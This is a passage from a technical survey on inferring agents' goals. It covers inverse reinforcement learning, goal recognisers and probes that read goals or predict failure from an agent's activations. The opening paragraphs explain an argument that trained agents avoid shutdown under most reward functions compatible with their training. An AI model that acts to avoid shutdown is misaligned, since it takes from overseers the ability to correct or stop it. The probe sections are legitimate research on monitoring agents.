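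An observer may still be able to predict the agent's behaviour if most of the compatible goals lead to the same action. Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that can shut down or carry on in a situation unlike any in training. Shutting down leads to a state it can visit only once, but it could collect rewards repeatedly in some other states. If a compatible reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the repeatable states gives another compatible function, under which the agent should carry on. With n suitable states, the agent should avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions, or 90% if n is 9.

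To conclude that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown, they also assume that it has learned a goal and that training picks that goal at random from the set. The second assumption seems doubtful. Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour when they repeated training with different random seeds, which suggests that training favours some compatible goals over others. They expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide more frequent rewards.

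### How shaping hides the reward

Even observing the agent in every state wouldn't necessarily identify its reward function. Potential-based shaping replaces a reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor (how much the agent values a reward one step later, relative to one now) and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Over a long episode, the added terms come to

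[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first cancels, so all policies that start in the same state gain or lose the same amount of reward, and the best policy stays the best.

The cancellation depends on using the state that the agent actually reaches. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when IRL stores a shaped reward as a function of state and action alone, the stored value includes the potential of the state that the action led to in training. If the same action later leads to a different state, that value is no longer correct.

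For example, let the coin in cell 10 be worth 1 and end the episode, and let γ = 0.9. Choose Φ to be the discounted value of being in each cell, which is 1 in cell 9, 0.9 in cell 8, 0.81 in cell 7 and 0.729 in cell 6. In cell 7, the shaped rewards are

- right: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0
- left: 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15

In every cell, pressing "right" earns 0 and pressing "left" earns a negative number, so this table perfectly predicts the agent's behaviour in the original corridor.

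If the controls are swapped so that pressing "right" moves the agent left, an agent that wants the coin should press "left". The table still ranks "right" above "left" in every cell, which is now the wrong order and therefore a ranking failure. Following the table takes the agent to cell 0 and keeps it there.

Storing the reward as a function of the next state as well would solve this problem, because pressing "left" in cell 7 now leads to cell 8 and would earn 0. But the swapped controls also make "right" lead from cell 7 to cell 6, which never happened in the original corridor. The behaviour there is therefore compatible with any reward for this transition, and a method that learns a separate reward for every transition would have to guess it.

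### Separating the reward from the rules

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to remove the effects of shaping. It trains a learner to imitate an expert, together with a discriminator that tries to tell their moves apart. The discriminator estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)],

where π is the learner's policy and f is a learned function. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the learner.

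If the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, so exp(f) = π(a | s) and f is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. This is also the action's advantage, which is the value of taking the action minus the value of the state. The table for the corridor without random errors also contained advantages, so an unrestricted f has the same problem when the rules change.

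Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h accounts for the reward shaping, and g, which depends only on the state, is the reward to use in other environments. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant.

They also prove that, when the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour in one environment will give the right policy under any other rules for how actions change the state. Conversely, a reward that works under all possible rules must depend only on the state. The first result requires that every state in the training environment be connected to every other by a chain of links, where two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same place.

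The corridor satisfies this condition. Cells 4 and 6 are linked through cell 5, and cells 0 and 1 are linked because a step into the wall leaves the agent in cell 0. A ring of ten cells doesn't satisfy it if the agent must move at every step, because the agent then alternates between even and odd cells whatever it does. We therefore can't infer a preference for even cells from its choices.

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward and gave optimal behaviour under new transition rules. A version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour under the new rules.

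In a second test, they moved a wall in a small maze to block the old route. Only the reward inferred by state-only AIRL consistently led the agent to the goal. They then trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and tried to use the reward inferred from its behavior to train an ant with two disabled front legs. The table shows the average return over five runs.

| Method | Return with two legs disabled |
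|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL, copied policy | −58.8 |

GAIL imitates the expert without recovering a reward, and its policy was nearly optimal for the healthy ant but failed to move the disabled one forward. With AIRL's reward, the disabled ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs. This was a success, though the ant's return was only 41% of what the true reward achieved. The comparison with GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories, is less informative because GAN-GCL also performed badly on most of the tasks that involved no transfer.

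Ignoring actions can lower performance even in the original environment. On the running task Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. A state-only reward may not be able to express an agent's preferences about its actions, such as a dislike of effort.

The same restriction appears in later work on AIRL. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats that AIRL can identify the true reward up to a constant only if that reward depends on the state alone. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses algebra to revisit the conditions on the environment and proposes a hybrid method for transferring rewards. It also describes several successors to AIRL, including one that learns a state-dependent cost function designed to tolerate noise in the demonstrations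 and in the control of the system.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

Another approach is to observe an agent with the same reward under different rules. Cao and colleagues work out how much this can reveal. They assume that the agent favours better actions but takes every action with some probability. If an observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly, then for any function v that assigns a value to each state, the reward

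r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy. Here T gives the transition probabilities, the sum is over next states, and λ controls how random the agent's choices are.

The corridor has 11 cells and two actions, so there are 22 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 11 independent numbers, the probability of going right in each cell. This leaves 11 unknowns, one for each value of v.

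Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent in a sufficiently different second environment, or with a different discount factor, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an easier condition to check. Writing the formula for each environment and setting the two rewards equal gives one equation for every state and action, with the values of the states in both environments as the unknowns. For n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. For two corridors with 11 cells each, the required rank is 21.

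The condition is simpler if only the discount factor differs. With two actions, the difference between their transition matrices must have rank n − 1. The walled corridor meets this condition, so observing a patient mouse and an impatient mouse with the same reward would be enough. The ring of ten cells fails, with a rank of 8 instead of 9, because neither mouse can choose between even and odd cells.

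Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, observing any number of agents in such environments isn't enough to identify the full reward. A mouse may like having the lights on, but if nothing it does affects them, its behaviour won't show this. The missing information would matter if a new maze had a light switch. It may be harmless in other cases, and Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two agents produces the best policy in a third environment without being fully identified.

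The theorems make strong assumptions about what the observer knows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined a toy problem with two experts whose discount factors were unknown. For every pair of discount factors tried, exactly one reward (up to a constant) reproduced the experts' behaviour, but around 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. Small errors in the transition probabilities are also a problem because they can change the rank of a matrix, so Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

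According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a researcher who can freely choose the test environments needs only a few to remove the ambiguity that comes from limited observations. But the agent must have the same reward in all of them, which may not be true of the maze network that went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

### Predicting goals from an agent's training

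When an agent's behaviour in training is consistent with several goals, its training history may help to predict which one it will pursue elsewhere. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most agents on another goal, and some agents also saw a distractor object that earned no reward. They tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

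The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. One trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the feature that was new. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red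 crosses.

Brown and Young model these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It describes each agent by ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training changes them. Training raises the value of the goal object towards a ceiling. The values of other objects change in proportion to their similarity to the goal, with the similarities estimated from the data. If training continues to the ceiling, the change in an object's value is

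(similarity of object to goal / similarity of goal to itself) × (ceiling − goal's starting value).

For an agent trained only on red crosses, the published parameters give a starting value of −1.38 and a ceiling of 1.43, so the goal's value rises by 2.82. A blue cross has a similarity ratio of 0.63, so its value rises from −1.19 to 0.57, while a red diamond has a ratio of 0.29 and rises from −1.76 to −0.94. The model converts these values to probabilities by exponentiating them and comparing the results with a score of 1 for reaching neither object. In a maze with both objects, it predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first 56% of the time, the red diamond first 12% and neither 32%.

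The formula also explains why a shared feature slows later learning. After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a higher value, so it is closer to its maximum and there is less left to learn.

The model had an average prediction error of 0.151, measured by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well (0.153). A version that considered only the last stage had an error of 0.204, and guessing each outcome with equal probability gave 0.368. The model's error barely changed for agents left out of the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two, the error was 0.185, about half that of guessing.

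All of these agents used the same network design and training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each one only once. They found that shape matters more than colour, whereas in the earlier experiment a simulated mouse trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. The estimated similarities may therefore be wrong for other objects or networks. Re-estimating them in the same way would take many tests, as the original fit used about 82,000 combinations of agent and test maze.

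## Goal recognisers that must learn each new domain

Goal recognition is a narrower problem than inverse reinforcement learning because the recogniser is given a list of candidate goals in advance. It takes a partial record of an agent's actions and selects the goal on the list that best explains them. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a kitchen robot that has to work out what a person is doing in time to fetch the right utensils. Goal recognition researchers usually call the environment a domain.

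Older recognisers rely on planning. An expert writes a model of the domain, listing what each action requires and changes, often in a formal language called PDDL. A planner, a program that searches for sequences of actions, then finds a good plan for each candidate goal, and the recogniser checks which plans fit the observed actions. These recognisers don't need retraining, because a new goal takes another run of the planner and a moved wall takes an edit to the model. But Amado and colleagues point out that the models are laborious to write, that incomplete models handle unlikely actions poorly, and that some recognisers have to run the planner repeatedly while the agent is acting.

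Learned recognisers do most of their computation before observing the agent, and they don't need a hand-written model. However, what they learn is specific to one domain and often to particular goals.

### One table of values per goal

Amado and colleagues' recogniser, GRAQL, uses Q-learning, as Xu and Rivera did for their taxis. For each candidate goal, it trains an agent that earns 100 points for reaching that goal and nothing otherwise. This produces a table of action values for the goal. GRAQL then divides each value by the total for its state to turn the table into a policy.

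Suppose the agent in the corridor from the previous section is in cell 7, and the candidate goals are the two ends, cells 0 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, which Amado and colleagues also used, a step right has a value of 100 × 0.9² = 81 in the table for cell 10, because the reward arrives on the third step. A step left has a value of 65.6, because the agent would have to come back. The agent therefore goes right with probability 81/(81 + 65.6) = 0.55 under the policy for cell 10, and with probability 0.45 under the policy for cell 0.

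GRAQL can compare the observed actions with each table in three ways:

- MaxUtil adds up the table's values for the observed actions. Three steps right score 81 + 90 + 100 = 271 in the table for cell 10 and only 117 in the table for cell 0.
- KL-divergence measures how far each goal's policy is from one that always takes the observed actions.
- Divergence Point finds the first observed action to which a goal's policy gives a probability of 0.1 or less. The later this happens, the better the goal fits.

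These measures can disagree. Divergence Point cannot separate the two ends of the corridor because both policies always give a step towards the other end a probability of at least 0.45. MaxUtil favours nearby goals. If the agent walks left from cell 7, MaxUtil selects cell 10 for the first two steps, scores the two goals equally after the third and selects cell 0 only after the fourth.

### Results with and without noise

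Amado and colleagues compared GRAQL with Ramírez and Geffner's planning recogniser in three domains: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and navigating a grid (SkGrid). Each domain had ten problems, each with four candidate goals chosen to be easy to confuse. They measured accuracy by counting wrong goals rejected as well as right goals named, so picking one of the four at random would score 0.625 on average.

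Given every action of an optimal plan, the KL-divergence version of GRAQL made no mistakes in any domain. The planning recogniser scored 0.96 for blocks, 0.78 for Hanoi and 0.90 for SkGrid. With only 10% of the actions, or about one action per plan, KL-divergence still scored at least 0.90 in every domain, while the planning recogniser fell to between 0.44 and 0.72. The planning recogniser often returned several goals because it could not distinguish between them.

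Amado and colleagues added noise by inserting two suboptimal actions into each plan and then using the planner to find a new route to the goal from there. The table shows the accuracy without and with this noise when the recogniser was given half of the actions.

| | Blocks | Hanoi | SkGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAQL, MaxUtil | 1.00 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| GRAQL, KL-divergence | 1.00 → 0.62 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.75 |
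| GRAQL, Divergence Point | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.72 → 0.57 |
| Planning recogniser | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.88 → 0.88 |

GRAQL's advantage in noisy environments depends on the domain and the measure, although Amado and colleagues conclude that it is superior there. The planning recogniser had the highest accuracy in SkGrid with noise, and noise hardly affected it in any domain. KL-divergence, the best measure for optimal agents, did no better than a random pick in the noisy blocks problems. Someone using GRAQL would therefore need to know how erratic the agent is before choosing a measure, even if all the tables for the domain are already trained.

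### The cost of new goals and domains

In these tests, GRAQL had a table for every goal, and each table came from the same domain where Amado and colleagues used it. The value of stepping right in cell 7 depends on where the goal and walls are, so a table for one goal or layout can be wrong for another. Five domains with 20 goals each need 100 tables. Adding a goal to one domain requires another table, and adding a sixth domain with 20 goals requires 20 more. Moving a wall in one domain could make all of its tables out of date.

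In *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), training one GRAQL table for a small grid took about 485 seconds. At that rate, 100 tables would take more than 13 hours. Training takes longer in continuous domains. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) reports that DRACO, a successor to GRAQL that handles continuous states, took ten hours to learn five goals in a simulated car park, or about 200 hours per 100 goals.

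### Two hundred examples from a new map

A recogniser might need less training in a new domain if it could reuse part of what it learned in an old one. In *A Transfer Learning Method for Goal Recognition Exploiting Cross-Domain Spatial Features*, Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020) tried this with maps from the video game StarCraft. Their recogniser was a convolutional neural network that took a 512-by-512 picture showing the obstacles, free tiles, start, ten possible goals and path so far, and output a probability for each goal.

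Duhamel and colleagues first trained the network on 16,000 paths from a single map with fixed start and goal positions. The paths came from a route-finding algorithm that sometimes chose a worse step, to imitate a human player. They cut the paths off after 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their length. Many other studies, including Amado and colleagues', remove random steps instead. Duhamel and colleagues avoided this because the remaining steps can include the agent's last ones, which reveal the goal.

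They then adapted the network to five new maps, each with a new start and new goals, by keeping the early layers fixed and retraining the later ones. One "shot" was one example for each goal and path length, or 40 examples in total.

With no examples from the new map, the network did no better than chance, which is 10% for ten goals. One shot still gave poor results. With four or five shots (160 to 200 examples), it was almost as accurate as a network fully trained on one map. Ten shots caused slight overfitting. Retraining all the layers, or all but one, worked badly because 200 examples are too few to fit so many parameters. Freezing five or six of the seven convolutional layers left too few parameters to adapt.

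Without examples, the network was almost certain to fail. All ten goals look the same in the picture, and the network's third output, for instance, stands for whichever place was goal three on the original map. The network cannot identify goal three on a new map, however well it interprets paths. This is a ranking failure, but it may come mostly from how the network labels its answers, and retraining may partly consist of learning the new labels.

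Two hundred examples is only 1.25% of the original training set. But Duhamel and colleagues compared the adapted network with one trained on a full set, so it isn't clear how much worse a network trained from scratch on the same 200 examples would have done. The new maps also came from the same game and used the same movement rules, picture format and number of goals.

### New goals in a familiar domain

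Shamir and colleagues treat the arrival of new goals as part of the recognition problem, which they call Online Dynamic Goal Recognition. They divide the problem into three periods. Domain learning begins when the recogniser receives the states and actions, goal adaptation begins when it receives a set of goals, and inference begins when it receives observations. GRAQL can't start learning until it has the goals, so its training delays recognition whenever the goals change. Shamir and colleagues move most of this training into the domain learning period.

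The GATLing method trains Q-tables for a few base goals and combines them into a table for each new goal. In an empty 8-by-8 grid, the base goals were three corners, (1,6), (6,6) and (6,1). If the new goal is (4,4) and the agent is at (2,2), the new goal is in the same direction as (6,6), so the cosine similarity of the two directions is 1. The other two corners each have a similarity of 0.51. GATLing exponentiates these numbers and scales them to add up to 1, which gives a weight of 45% to the table for (6,6) and about 28% to each of the others. When the agent is at (5,5), (4,4) and (6,6) are in opposite directions, so the weight of the table for (6,6) falls to 10%.

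Building a table this way took 1.56 seconds, about 300 times faster than training one. The method's accuracy averaged 0.97 over tests with two to four goals and 10% to 50% of the actions, compared with 0.99 for GRAQL. In a 9-by-9 grid with two walls, the method scored 0.96 and GRAQL 0.93, but these tests had only two candidate goals. Directions on the map ignore walls, so the method should do worse in a real maze. Shamir and colleagues expect it to fail where values change abruptly from one state to the next.

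Shamir and Mirsky's method, GRAML, doesn't need a policy for each new goal. It trains a network to convert a sequence of states and actions into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that sequences leading to the same goal have similar embeddings. The similarity of two sequences is exp(−d), where d is the sum of the absolute differences between their embeddings, so d = 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.90 and d = 2 gives 0.14. To add a goal, the user supplies one example of an agent reaching it. GRAML compares each new observation with the examples and names the goal whose example is most similar.

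The table compares its accuracy with that of GRAQL, DRACO and a version of DRACO that uses one policy for all goals. The recognisers observed every action in these tests.

| Domain | GRAML | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Grids with walls or lava | 0.82 | 0.90 (GRAQL) |
| Continuous mazes | 0.80 | 0.84 (DRACO) |
| Car park | 0.89 | 0.71 (one-policy DRACO) |
| Robot arm | 0.92 | 0.95 (one-policy DRACO) |

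GRAML was usually slightly less accurate, but it adapted much faster. Adding goals took no computation if an expert provided the examples. If a planner had to generate them, it took about 75 seconds per goal in the grids. In the car park, where GRAML generated its own examples, adapting to a set of goals took 36 seconds.

These experiments tested GRAML on new goals in the domain where it had trained. Shamir and Mirsky warn that even in that domain, it may not recognise goals in areas that its training sequences never covered. A new domain with different states or actions would need a new network, because the size of the input depends on both.

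### New domains as well as new goals

*General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) extends the problem to a series of tasks in which the domain can also change. The recogniser starts with a distribution of domains it may encounter and learns what it can from them. For each task, it adapts to the domain, then to the candidate goals, and finally infers the agent's goal from the observations. It can store what it learned for later tasks.

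Elhadad and Mirsky's first implementation still used only one domain. It used goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the policy takes the goal as an additional input and trains on many goals at once. In a continuous maze with four rooms, this policy needed about 2 million updates to become nearly optimal for goals anywhere in the maze. A policy for a single goal needed roughly 200,000 to 300,000 updates in one run and still hadn't learned the task after 2 million in another. Training for all goals therefore took about as many updates as training seven to ten successful single-goal policies. Elhadad and Mirsky measured how well the policies reached their goals. The results are encouraging for recognition, but they don't show how accurately a recogniser would identify another agent's goal.

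Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use meta-reinforcement learning as a second approach to new domains. It trains a policy on many related domains to find a starting point from which a few updates are enough to learn a new one. Suppose a policy had a single adjustable number, with ideal values of 1, 2 and 6 in three training mazes. Meta-learning would start it at around 3. A new maze with an ideal value of 4 would need only a small adjustment, but one with an ideal value of 40 would still need a lot of training.

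The recogniser Meta-AURA starts from a policy trained in this way and fine-tunes it for each new domain and goal. For continuous mazes, the training layouts ranged from 6-by-6 to 9-by-9 with different starts, goals and obstacles, and the test maze was an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms. The discrete grids were all 9-by-9, and the training layouts varied the positions of the goal and lava squares. The other version, GC-AURA, used a goal-conditioned policy for a robot arm, which worked for new goals without further training.

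Elhadad and colleagues report fast adaptation and high recognition accuracy for both versions. The test maze was larger than any training maze, which makes this a harder test than moving the goal. But Meta-AURA assumes that all domains have the same states and actions and can differ only in their rules and rewards, so it could not use the same policy for a maze and a robot arm.

These methods would need different amounts of training for five domains with 20 goals each. The table uses the numbers of base goals from the experiments, and larger domains might need more.

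| Method | Trained in advance | For one new goal | For a sixth domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAQL | 100 tables | 1 table | 20 tables |
| GATLing, 3 base goals per domain | 15 tables | A weighted average of tables | 3 tables |
| GRAML, 5 base goals per domain | 25 policies and 5 networks | 1 example | 5 policies and 1 network |
| GC-AURA | 5 policies | Nothing, or brief fine-tuning | 1 policy |
| Meta-AURA, if states and actions match | 1 policy | Brief fine-tuning | Brief fine-tuning |

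### Language models as recognisers

A large language model can attempt goal recognition without training in the domain, using its general knowledge and a written description of the problem. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested several frontier models on standard PDDL problems and got uneven results. Some models improved with more observations and, once they had all of them, came close to the accuracy of a recogniser based on landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan for a goal must make true at some point. But observations are complete only once the agent has finished, which is too late for a kitchen robot to help.

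Other models kept predicting the goals that their general knowledge made likely, however much evidence they received. In a kitchen, such a model might predict that someone will make coffee in the morning, and still predict coffee after it is shown the person breaking four eggs into a bowl. A new threshold wouldn't help, because the model ranks the goals in the wrong order.

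## Probes that read goals and plans from an agent's activations

Goal recognisers have to wait for the agent to act. A probe takes the agent's activations as input, so in principle it can identify a goal before the first move. But activations also contain plenty of information the agent isn't using, and a probe reads that just as easily.

### How to fit a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a mouse's network registers which side of the maze the cheese is on. They run the network on many mazes, record the activations h at one layer, and label each record 1 if the cheese was on the right and 0 if it was on the left. A linear probe then computes

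p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a probability. If the layer had only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and the weights were 2 and −1 with b = 0, the sum would be 2.5 and p would be 0.92. The loss is −ln p = 0.08 if the cheese was on the right and −ln(1 − p) = 2.58 if it was on the left. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss. It usually also penalises large weights, since real layers have thousands of activations and a probe with that many weights can memorise a small dataset.

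Activations from the same run resemble each other, so a probe can score well by recognising a run it trained on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four.

High accuracy on new mazes shows that a linear classifier can extract the cheese's location from the activations, but not that the network uses the location to choose its moves. Showing that requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. If copying activations from a maze with cheese on the left makes the mouse turn left when the cheese is on the right, those activations affect its choice.

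The same work combines the two methods. It patches activations from runs where a language model wrote out its reasoning into runs where it answered immediately, then trains a probe to predict which patches recover the right answer. On average, only 17% of patches recovered the right answer for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Cheese, corners and an untrained network

Researchers have used probes to compare three networks that control the simulated mouse of Langosco and colleagues: one that seeks cheese, one that seeks the top right corner because the cheese was always there in training, and one with random weights. Only the first needs the cheese's location, so the researchers predicted that probes for that location would score higher on its later layers than on those of the other two. The probes did score higher there, and also on the middle layers.

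However, probes on the untrained network also scored above the baseline of 0.5. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the picture, so even random weights leave some trace of the cheese near its original position. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also carry the picture forward, and the scores spiked at these connections. A score above 0.5 is therefore evidence of a goal only if it also exceeds the untrained network's score.

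The researchers next put both cheese and a red gem in the maze. In the cheese-seeking network's middle and later layers, the probes located the cheese and the mouse better than the gem. The gem was harder to locate than the cheese even in the original picture, so their scores can't be compared directly. But the mouse was harder still to locate in the picture, and probes on the later layers located it well. The probes located the gem about as well in the cheese-seeking network as in the untrained one, which suggests that the network did not learn to track gems during training.

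The researchers first described probe scores as a proxy for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They withdrew this description after a commenter pointed out that it conflicts with the data processing inequality, I(C; f(X)) ≤ I(C; X), under which processing an input X can't add information about C. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 25 squares, the picture provides at most log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits about its location, and no later layer can provide more than the picture does. Probe scores can still rise from one layer to the next, because the network may rearrange the information into a form that a simple classifier can extract. The score measures how much information the probe can extract, so it depends on the probe as well as the network.

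They also sketched a detector that takes a list of possible targets, trains a probe for each on 1,500 recorded mazes, and predicts that the network is pursuing the target with the highest score. It correctly picked cheese over the gem and worked to some extent when a yellow star replaced the gem. But it can't distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it, since a network needs the cheese's location to do either. It also can't detect corner-seeking, because probes found the top right corner in every network. A maze with new objects would need a new probe for each, and a new comparison with an untrained network.

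### Distractors in a language model's grid

Arghal and colleagues applied behavioural tests and probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received each grid as text, with one token per cell, and chose one move at a time.

They first checked whether irrelevant changes to the grid affected the agent's behaviour. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. Over 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in any measure. However, the share of optimal moves fell roughly linearly as the distance to the goal increased to 20 steps.

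A useless key also affected the model. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. These were about 3% of all its moves, so the effect was small. The effect was larger in grids with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, where the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs in these grids, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key.

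Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer inferring goals from the model's routes might conclude that the key was one of its goals, although its instructions gave it no reason to pursue the key. A probe for the key's location wouldn't show whether this conclusion was right, because the model would also have to represent the key to avoid it.

### Maps, plans and the effect of reasoning

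To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before it began to reason. They trained probes to predict from these activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating the prediction for every cell produces a map.

On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network identified up to 75.7% of cells correctly, while a linear probe identified 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The comparison seems weak evidence for that, because the linear probe adds the contributions of the activations and the cell's coordinates. For any given set of activations, it can only divide the grid into a few regions with straight borders, one per cell type, so it can't predict scattered walls correctly even if the activations encode every wall linearly.

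The better probe recovered 83% to 99% of goal cells and 72% to 100% of agent cells, depending on grid size. It also mislabelled neighbouring cells as the goal or agent and often missed walls. When it was limited to a single cell for the goal or the agent, its prediction was on average less than two steps from the correct cell, even in the largest grids. Layer 15, the middle layer tested, gave the best maps. Layer 7 already contained information about the goal, and accuracy declined by layer 23. One probe worked on all five grid sizes, although probes trained on a single size were more accurate for small grids.

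Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against the map decoded from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a missing goal. This is plausible, but the percentage needs a baseline. Two of the four directions are often optimal in an open grid, so some mistakes would count as right even on a badly wrong map. The real grid also fit the model's moves slightly better overall, with 87% of moves optimal compared with 83% on the decoded map.

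The probes read the map with 75% accuracy before the agent reasoned and 60% afterward. The neural-network probe's average error in the distance to the goal fell from 3.2 steps to 2.7, but it also explained slightly less of the variation in distance.

A separate decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use earlier guesses to improve later ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activations were better for predicting all of the first five moves correctly, which the decoder did 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A detector meant to read long-term plans should therefore use activations from before the model reasons, and one meant to predict the next action should use activations from afterwards.

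In a patching experiment, Arghal and colleagues copied the model's activations on one grid into its run on another grid that called for a different move. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the layers and positions where the probes had worked, but copying all layers at once did. The model may still use the information in a single layer, since other layers may hold copies that override the change. But the single-layer result does mean that a successful probe at layer 15 hasn't located where the model makes its decision.

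### Predicting failure in household tasks

*Goal-Drift Probes* tests whether probes can warn that an agent is about to fail, which is a more practical use. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that alternated between reasoning and acting in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or examining an object under a light (*Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, 2026).

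Linear probes identified the agent's task with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each task, so common tasks don't dominate it. But the agent's instructions state its task, so the probes may have only recovered the instruction, which wouldn't show that the agent was still following it.

Other linear probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. An agent that is still working after 25 steps is probably stuck, so a probe might do well just by estimating the step number. The researchers therefore removed everything in the activations that the step number could predict linearly, and the AUROC remained at least 0.939 at every layer. The probes also did much better than predictions based on behaviour, random projections of the activations or shuffled labels.

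| What changed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Types of task left out of training | 0.99 (mean) |
| Two separately collected sets of runs | 0.88–0.91 |
| A separate ALFWorld task set, about 970 runs | 0.88–0.90 |
| The agent, now Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.97–0.98 |

The original probe did worse on the separately collected runs than on the new tasks. Its score fell from 0.989 to 0.90, which means it ranked about nine times as many pairs of runs wrongly. It may therefore have learned some peculiarities of the first collection. The Llama result supports the method, but it doesn't show that a trained probe transfers between agents. Qwen's activations at each layer consist of 3,584 numbers and Llama's of 4,096, so the two agents can't share a linear probe without some way of translating between their activations.

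### Failure without a changed goal

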